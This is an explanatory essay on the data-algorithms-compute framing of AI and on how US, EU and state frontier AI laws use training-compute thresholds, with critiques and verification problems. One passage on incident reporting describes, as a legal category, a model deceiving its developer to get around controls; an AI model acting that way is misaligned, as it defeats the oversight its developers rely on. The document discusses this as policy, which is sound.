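# What the data, algorithms and compute framing leaves out of AI policy

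## What the data, algorithms and compute framing says

The AI triad describes modern artificial intelligence as the product of three inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar who later became the White House special advisor on AI, gave it that name in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published the paper in August 2020. Buchanan noted that computer scientists had long divided machine learning this way. The description has since become common in AI policy, and many laws on advanced AI apply to models based on one of the inputs, the computing power used to train them.

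Buchanan summarized the idea in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." In older systems, designers wrote human knowledge into the program. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew heavily on advice from grandmasters. A machine learning system instead derives its rules from examples. The examples are the data, the algorithm is the method of learning from them, and computing power (usually "compute") is the hardware capacity for the arithmetic.

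The paper uses GPT-3, a text generator OpenAI introduced in 2020, as its example. The engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They built an algorithm with about 175 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and gave it the task of predicting the next word. High-performance computers then ran for days. The finished system wrote some text that 88 percent of readers found convincingly human. In this account, "algorithm" covers the learning method, the design of the network, and the 175 billion learned numbers. Such a broad meaning is harmless in a primer but causes trouble when someone wants to write a rule that depends on the word.

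### The policies behind the three inputs

*The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, which Buchanan wrote for people who set national strategy, links each input to a different kind of policy. According to a reader's online summary of the paper, if algorithms decide who leads, the scarce resource is talent, meaning the small number of researchers who can design the next generation of learning systems. If data decides, governments matter because they hold medical records, satellite imagery and intelligence archives, and because somebody has to deal with bias in the data before it reaches systems that affect people's lives. If compute decides, the place to act is the chip supply chain. On this reading, the triad includes talent as the source of algorithms.

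Buchanan emphasised compute. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs that same summer, he argued that policymakers gave data and algorithms plenty of attention but treated compute as a dull commodity. By OpenAI's count, the compute behind top AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Three countries (Japan, the Netherlands and the United States) controlled more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. He therefore proposed restricting exports of chips or of the machines that make them. He thought the machines were the more promising target because China was less likely to be able to build them itself, but he conceded that shutting out Western competitors might help Chinese industry in the long run. He also wanted more research funding and affordable compute for universities, so that academics could keep training experts. He attributed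 the failure of China's early chip programme, begun in 1977, partly to a lack of experienced engineers.

Other analysts at CSET had already used a broader framework. In *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, published seven months before Buchanan's paper, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) compared the United States and China. They called hardware, data and algorithms the "building blocks" of AI, and added "enablers", which were the workforce of researchers and engineers, research funding and private investment. They also described slower-changing national conditions that underlie both, such as universities, immigration and research networks. They doubted that algorithms would give either country a durable lead, because the field published its methods and shared its tools so freely, but they counted skilled people among the main American strengths. A country may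 therefore lose its lead in published methods while keeping an advantage in the people who know how to use them.

The narrower version spread more widely. Buchanan joined the White House in 2021, and he and a few colleagues spent that year and the next putting chip export controls in place. The three-part scheme is still in use. In March 2026 the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) announced a white paper, "Financing the AI Triad", which argues that countries should treat investment in the three inputs as core economic infrastructure.

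In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan took a firmer but more limited view than the 2020 texts did. He said he had come to see computing power as "the fulcrum" around 2018 to 2020, when researchers worked out the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute, data and parameters. He said those laws had held for the five years since, but that a lead in compute only "buys us time". He divided competition with China into three contests: building the best models, spreading them through the world market, and getting them into use in national security. He said compute had helped substantially with the first. On the third, he warned that Britain and France invented the tank but Germany worked out how to use it. He also worried that American intelligence agencies had lost some of the people who understood AI best. (Buchanan disclosed that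 he advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies.) Although Buchanan named the triad, he does not treat it as a full account of what makes AI matter, because in his account adoption and skilled people also matter and more chips can't replace them.

### How a model is made and used

A language model goes through stages that the three-part scheme does not distinguish. The largest has usually been pre-training, in which software splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and the model learns to predict the next one. The computer compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026) puts the training data at trillions of tokens, much of it from the public internet, with licensed, proprietary and machine-generated text added.

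A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training is all later training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The GPT-3 in Buchanan's example had very little training beyond pre-training, which helps explain why three inputs seemed enough to describe it.

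Inference, which Imbrie and colleagues defined as "the process of running existing neural networks", uses the finished model without changing its parameters. Every question a user asks requires new computation, and a developer can choose to use more of it on a hard question than on an easy one.

### Counting the operations

Compute is the input with a convenient unit, the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The laws use the total number of operations over all of training. This is easy to confuse with the figure chip makers quote, operations per second, which is a speed. Buchanan's article gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second, kept up for a day. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

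Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from can estimate the total without seeing the computers:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For GPT-3, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Six times their product is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the figure that Buchanan's speed and duration give.

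A larger case shows where current models stand against the legal lines. The biggest version of Llama 3, which the company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure for Meta's training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of the 10^26 threshold in US state laws. A model of the same size would have crossed the EU threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach the US one.

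Training compute is a convenient measure for regulators. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure, which providers can estimate fairly easily, so regulators can set one threshold instead of two. In the same paragraph, the Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

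The formula itself shows some of the imperfection. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which only a fraction of the parameters work on any one token, and for these N counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Trinity Large is about as large as the big Llama and learned from slightly more text, yet its count is roughly 29 times lower and falls well below the European threshold. The count doesn't show whether it is 29 times less capable. The formula has no term for the quality of the data or the learning method, and it leaves out what happens after training ends.

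### The argument against rules built on an input

Critics of compute thresholds usually point to something that the number leaves out and conclude that the law has a hole in it. That step is too quick. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises, with X standing for the missing factor:

1. A rule applies only when an input, such as training compute, passes a set level.
2. What a model can do, or the harm it can cause, also depends on X.
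3. X can change while the measured input stays the same.
4. The rule's duties do not reach X.

Therefore the rule misses X.

The second and third premises clearly hold for the number of people who use a model. The same trained model may serve a hundred engineers inside one company or a hundred million members of the public, and the possible harm differs greatly even though the training compute is identical. Post-training is a harder case because a law may count the compute it uses. The European threshold refers to cumulative training compute, so a long reinforcement learning run adds to the total. The third premise then holds only where post-training adds a lot of ability for little computation.

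Critics most often skip the fourth premise. A law's trigger (the condition that makes it apply) and its duties (what it then requires) need not concern the same quantity. Buchanan still defends the Biden administration's use of the Defense Production Act to make AI companies hand over their safety test results. The 2023 executive order behind that requirement, since repealed, selected companies by training compute and then required them to report on how their models behaved. The rule therefore reached something beyond the input for models above the compute threshold, but the fourth premise is automatically true for models below it, since no duty applied to them. A rule can cover the wrong models, which calls for a different trigger, or it can require too little or the wrong things for the models it covers, which calls for more or better duties.

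A factor can satisfy all four premises and still change capability too little to warrant legislators' attention, so assessing the second premise requires measurement as well as logic.

Defenders of the triad can object that most of the supposedly missing factors are algorithms. Post-training is a learning method, and the software that gives a model tools and memory is code. Researchers write algorithms, and testing shows whether the algorithms work. Policy writers do use the word "algorithms" this broadly. Frierson's 2024 paper *Bolstering U.S. AI Superiority*, which urges the US Congress to plan its AI spending around the triad, puts both military testing centres and visas for skilled immigrants under algorithms. Buchanan's own pairing of algorithms with human capital also suggests this broad meaning.

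The objection mostly succeeds in defending the triad as a description of AI, though it stretches the word "algorithms" a long way to include immigration policy and still doesn't cover the number of users. It fails to defend rules triggered by an input, because a category that contains training methods, software, visas and test ranges gives a regulator nothing to measure. Data can be measured in tokens and compute in FLOP, but algorithms have no comparable unit. Researchers can measure an algorithm's improvement by how much less compute it needs to reach the same test score, but somebody must first choose and run the test, and by then the regulator is measuring what the model can do. In practice, a law based on the triad uses compute in its trigger and omits whatever policymakers have classed as algorithms.

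## What frontier AI laws measure and what they require

Most rules on frontier AI apply above a set number of computing operations, but the duties they impose often have little to do with computing. For example, developers must publish a safety plan, report serious accidents, or leave employees free to warn of dangers.

Legislators who set a compute threshold must also decide which computation counts towards it, whether the company must also be large, and who may change the number later. Once one of a company's models meets the threshold, a law can regulate every model the company makes. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 worked this way, but the version that became law doesn't.

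### The federal order and the European presumption

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by their performance (Federal Register, 2023). Such a model does well, or someone could easily modify it to do well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Nobody can tell which models meet that definition without testing them. The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to set and update technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequence data, such as records of DNA. Neither the EU nor the three states that now have frontier AI laws copied the lower threshold for biological models.

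Developers above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (its learned parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Anyone with a computing cluster in a single data centre, joined by fast network links and theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second, also had to report its location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Unlike the red-team requirement, the cluster requirement concerned only an input. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (The White House, 2025).

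The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The burden of proof then falls on the developer, who can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains.

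The Commission can also include a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what it should consider, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, test results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation it writes under powers the Act gives it. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Act cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

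The EU AI Act also counts computation broadly. A recital in its explanatory preamble includes all computation meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Separate rules cover companies that modify someone else's model.

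### How California narrowed its law

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the fine-tuning alone took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of Wiener's next bill, summarises what SB 1047 would have required. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training began and keep the ability to shut a model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and set up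 a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether people used it in risky settings or for critical decisions.

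The point about small models is correct, but it is a reason to add a trigger for dangerous small models, not to exempt large ones. The separate complaint about basic functions is that the bill would burden harmless uses of models above the threshold. Lighter duties would reduce that burden but would not address small models.

An earlier version of SB 53, from July 2025, would have covered small, dangerous models from big laboratories, but not from small ones. It defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties extended to all of that developer's foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks). A developer could leave some models out, but its published protocol had to explain how it did so. The Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation each year, but adding poorer companies,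 or companies well behind the frontier, would have required a new law.

The same July analysis proposed two more changes. One would exempt companies with annual revenue below $100 million, to spare start-ups. The other would require yearly third-party audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop.

Legislators had removed much of this by September. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), attributes the changes to "opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, and the state chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it. Legislators removed foundation models below the compute threshold, so the law no longer covered a large developer's smaller models. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.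 They also removed the Attorney General's power to change the definition and instead required the state's Department of Technology to send the legislature recommendations every year.

The duties shrank too. The final text has no audit requirement. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and whistleblower protection no longer covered contractors, only employees. Instead of publishing their assessments of the risks from models they used internally, developers would send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The July version counted any theft of a foundation model's weights as a critical safety incident. The final text counts a theft only if it leads to death, injury, or a harm that qualifies under another part of the definition.

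Some changes broadened the bill. The threshold for a "catastrophic" risk dropped from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The bill also once again covered companies with a very large model but little revenue, which the July amendments would have exempted, though it gave them fewer duties.

The enacted law, archived online by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. A developer that trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for dangerous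 capabilities, decides whether to release a model, secures model weights and handles the risks of internal use. Because affiliates' revenue counts, this second tier can include a small laboratory that belongs to a very large company.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, and so kept the gap that Newsom had described in 2024. The legislature acknowledged this in a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". Newsom's two decisions are easiest to reconcile if he mainly objected to attaching strict duties to a rough measure.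 Under SB 53, a company that the threshold wrongly catches has to publish some documents, whereas SB 1047 might have stopped it from releasing a model.

### New York adopts California's trigger

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, had more ambitious terms when state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. It required annual independent audits and included whistleblower protections that extended to contractors. It even based fines on compute, so a first violation could cost up to 5 percent of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models. The bill also covered any model made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a frontier model's outputs.

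The Senate's later print of the act (2025), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, omitted the audits, the whistleblower section and the compute-based fines. Its trigger still differed from California's. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, and a distilled model counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The duties applied to companies once they had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

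The December text also imposed stricter duties. A large developer could not deploy a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The tests in the developer's safety protocol had to cover what might happen if someone modified the model, ran it with more computing resources, or combined it with other software. These changes come after the large training run, so although the law's trigger relied on compute, it required developers to examine several things that a count of training compute leaves out.

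Hochul had signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State New York (2025) reported that her opening proposal in the negotiations nearly copied SB 53. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

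The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the earlier article with California's definition of a frontier model and the $500 million revenue test. It also removes the cost floor and the clause on distilled models, two changes that had opposite effects.

The cost floor narrowed the law's coverage, and would have narrowed it further each year as compute got cheaper. The December text priced compute at market rates for cloud services when training began. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour the run costs $139 million and the law applies. If the price falls to $1 an hour, the same run costs $69 million and is exempt, which couldn't happen without the floor.

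Removing the distillation clause narrows the law. The law now covers a distilled model only if its own training passes 10^26 operations, and the amended text doesn't list the larger model's training among the computation to include. The Center for Data Innovation notes that distillation and similar methods reproduce much of a large model's behaviour at a fraction of its cost, so the clause had addressed a real way to avoid the compute threshold.

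Measuring revenue instead of compute spending also changes which companies must meet the full set of duties. A start-up that spends $300 million on training and has almost no revenue would have had to meet every duty under the December version, but must meet only the lighter set under the amended one.

New York's amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and the list of things that tests must consider. They also cut maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The compute total now expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The December text used only the word "trained" and included only the final training run in its cost calculation. The amendments also require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

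The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two state laws as identical in scope except for a few extra qualifiers in New York's, such as an exemption for academic research at accredited universities in the state. New York's law is still stricter in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules and consider adding reporting requirements. The law gives that office no express power over the compute threshold, but the office can recommend changes in an annual report starting in 2028.

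### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. It has the same trigger, counting rule and revenue test as the other two states' laws. The state's online text shows 10^26 as "1026" because the superscript is missing. The duty to publish a framework begins in 2028. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, and the state's emergency management agency can only recommend updates.

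The law differs most in its audits. From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, but the law doesn't require the auditor to test the model. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes these as the first safety audits of frontier models that any state has required, though "safety audits" slightly overstates what the law requires.

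| Law | Trigger | What counts towards the compute total | Company-size test | Main duties | Who may update the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 with mainly biological sequence data; separate test for clusters | Computing power used to train the model, with no further detail | None | Report training plans, weight security and red-team results | Secretary of Commerce |
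| EU AI Act (2024) | Presumption above 10^25, which the developer may rebut; Commission may designate other models | All work to improve the model before release, including synthetic data generation | None | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 and over $100 million; lower line for fine-tuned versions | Training, with a separate count for fine-tuning | None beyond the cost of compute | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, safeguards, audits, ban on unreasonably risky release | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |
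| California SB 53 (2025) | Foundation model over 10^26 | Original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Over $500 million revenue for full duties | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protection | Legislature; Department of Technology recommends |
| New York RAISE, as signed December 2025 | Over 10^26 and over $100 million; distilled models over $5 million | Not specified; cost covers the final training run | Over $100 million total spending on compute for frontier models | Safety protocol, safeguards, ban on unreasonably risky deployment, incident reports in 72 hours | Legislature |
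| New York RAISE, as amended March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 72 hours, registration | Legislature; Department of Financial Services office recommends |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, annual audits from 2028, incident reports in 72 hours, whistleblower protection | Legislature; emergency management agency recommends |

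### Where data and algorithms appear

Compute is the only one of the triad's three terms with a numerical threshold in any of these triggers. The state laws also set a yes-or-no condition on data, since a foundation model must be trained on "a broad data set". This probably excludes a model trained only on protein sequences, even one above 10^26 operations. The 2023 executive order treated such models as more worrying than others and gave them a lower compute threshold. New York's December text had no breadth condition, so it would have covered a specialised model that was large and expensive enough.

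Algorithms have appeared in a trigger only once, in New York's clause on distillation, which identified models by how developers made them. The current state laws mention fine-tuning and reinforcement learning only to count their operations toward the compute total. The EU Act lists better algorithms as one reason for the Commission to revise the Act's compute threshold.

Europe's duties deal more with data. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, whether above or below 10^25 operations, to publish a summary of the content used for training and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. In the Commission's template for the summary, providers name their main sources, including the web domains they scraped most heavily. The summary mainly helps authors and publishers find out whether a company used their work, and a regulator can learn little from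 it about what the model can do. Providers must also keep technical documentation on all three parts of the triad (training methods, data and computing resources) and give it to the authorities on request. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation but not from the summary.

### Duties that reach beyond inputs

Four kinds of duty concern something other than the ingredients of a model, and they go to different depths.

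The requirement to have a safety framework reaches furthest into how a company works. In all three states, a large developer must describe how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it manages internal use. It must then follow what it wrote, which makes formerly voluntary promises enforceable. Releasing a "substantially modified" model requires a new transparency report, so the law can cover later training even when that training adds few operations. But the developer decides when a modification is substantial, and it may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

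Incident reports depend on what happens in the world, so in principle they cover harm from any source, including software that other people have built around a model. The state laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software only where the model "did not materially contribute". But most kinds of reportable incident require that someone has already died or been injured, or that a catastrophe has occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

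Whistleblower protection relies on what employees know, including facts that no framework would mention. California and Illinois protect staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not be covered, and would then depend on general whistleblower laws. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

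Audits let an outsider check whether a company does what it says. Of the three states, only Illinois requires them. Because the auditor measures each company against that company's own framework, a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass.

All four duties apply only to developers above the compute threshold, and they are much weaker for developers that the revenue test doesn't count as large. In New York and Illinois, the section that sets civil penalties for late incident reports and missing documents covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company with a model above 10^26 operations must still report an incident within 72 hours, but that section sets no fine for failing to report.

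## Training compute as a first filter

A compute threshold can be useful even if compute measures danger poorly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls training compute a "crude proxy" for what a model can do and an even cruder one for large-scale harm, but defends it as the best available way to decide which models regulators should look at more closely.

The argument for using training compute as a first filter links compute to risk in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, the error it makes when predicting text, in a regular way that scaling laws describe. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, and people rely on them more, so their failures do more damage. Each step has exceptions, which weaken the overall link. Larger models do worse at some tasks, certain abilities seem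 to appear suddenly, and harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well institutions respond. If every step had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else linked compute to risk, the correlation between the two would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Compute has practical advantages that partly make up for this. Large training runs are so expensive that developers plan them carefully and can estimate the total compute before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. Cloud companies, which rent out the chips, could check the total without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also hard to game. A developer could train a model to score just below the limit on a particular test, but cutting compute without improving its methods would make the model worse. Finally, runs that use more compute cost more, so a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups.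 On optimistic assumptions about chip rental, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million.

Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeded it would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the law required. The threshold alone could justify a few precautions, such as strong security during training, as long as developers could drop any that proved unnecessary. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they carry out a full ecological risk assessment. Heim and Koessler also think most AI rules should have no compute threshold. Discrimination by hiring tools, for example, calls for rules that cover those tools whatever the size of the model they use.

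A filter can make two kinds of mistake. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing, and the tests can show that the model is harmless. If it misses a dangerous model, nobody has to test it, so testing can't correct the mistake. This is a reason to set the threshold low, unless the regulator has another way to require tests for the models it misses.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

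Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in July 2024. Her employer, Cohere, which sells language models, summarised it for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). She argues against inferring capability from compute, and risk from capability. Developers can make a model more capable by cleaning its data, fine-tuning it or giving it tools, none of which needs much extra training compute. Some of the largest advances came from new designs, such as the transformer, the network architecture behind today's language models. Risk also depends on factors such as what the training data contained, where people use the model and how much work went into making it safe.

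Cohere's main evidence is that small models increasingly match or beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws count training operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as training a 180-billion-parameter model on about 670 billion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have used as much compute. The examples are better evidence that newer models achieve more with a given amount of compute, which is a problem for any threshold that stays the same for years.

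Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a crude proxy, citing her essay, but object that she overlooks what the threshold is for and misdescribes the laws that use it. The two sides therefore disagree less about the science than about whether a weak proxy is good enough for deciding who must test a model. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three positions in the literature: favouring well-designed compute thresholds, avoiding them, and using them only alongside closer measures of risk.

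In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) answer Hooker point by point. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but the views are their own. Heim is a co-author, so the study is not an independent second opinion. Hooker objects that small models can be dangerous, and they reply that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Hooker also objects that 10^25 and 10^26 are arbitrary, and they reply that regulators could choose a number that captures the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If better data lets developers achieve more with less compute, they say, regulators can adjust the threshold.

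The reply about designation is convincing only where a regulator has the power to designate models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the AI Act allows the Commission to designate ESM3, a model of proteins, even though it took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the European threshold. Officials in California, New York and Illinois couldn't do the same, because none of the three laws provides for designation. The reply about data has a different weakness. A regulator can move the threshold to reflect average progress, but can't use a single number to distinguish between two models that used the same compute and very different data.

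### How many models the filter catches

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had found 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Its database held more than 3,700 models, so a threshold at that level would exclude over 99 percent of them. Cohere wrote in 2024 that probably no existing model met the current thresholds. By Epoch's estimates, this was true of a threshold of 10^26 operations but not of 10^25, which OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 2023 with about 2.1 × 10^25.

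Outsiders can't be sure which models belong on the list. Epoch named another 22 models that might have passed 10^25 FLOP. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch inferred some of the totals from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision.

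*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named eight models as examples of the frontier in March 2025. Four are on Epoch's list: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0, o3 and Grok 3. The other four, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Tencent, are not, although some may be among the borderline cases. Only Grok 3 has an estimate above 10^26. The eight were informal examples, not a ranking, but they suggest that even the lower European threshold missed a good part of what experts then considered the frontier.

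xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch estimated the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumed that other models would be distributed below it much as they have been since 2010. The 2030 total falls to about 60 if investment stalls and rises to more than 500 if it booms. The projection covers only notable models, and counts a base model and its later post-trained versions as one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used a different method and gives a similar range of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

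Epoch's list stops in mid-2025, so it can't show whether the projection for 2027 is on track. A September 2025 analysis in *AI software progress*, an index of Epoch AI's research, suggests that compute and capability don't always rise together. It concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, but that GPT-6 was unlikely to follow the same pattern.

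### Checking a developer's figure

A regulator can calculate training compute from a model's size and data, using the 6ND formula, or from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically achieve 20 to 60 percent of peak speed. At 40 percent, the cluster would perform about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and would need about 67 days to reach Meta's total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If Meta had claimed that the cluster ran for only a week, the total calculated from the hardware would have been lower than Meta's by a factor of almost ten.

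Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both figures. This would expose large falsehoods but not small ones, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 operations could report 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, without raising suspicion. It could also falsify both figures consistently. Erben and colleagues suggest further checks, such as investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, protecting whistleblowers and asking cloud companies for records. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, some AI developers own their cloud provider, and a developer could split its work among several providers.

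In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) concludes that existing rules all rely on what companies report about themselves. Software can already recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against companies that try to disguise their work. Tamper-resistant meters inside chips would give stronger evidence, but estimates Ansari cites suggest they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Compute could therefore make external verification possible, but regulators do not have it yet.

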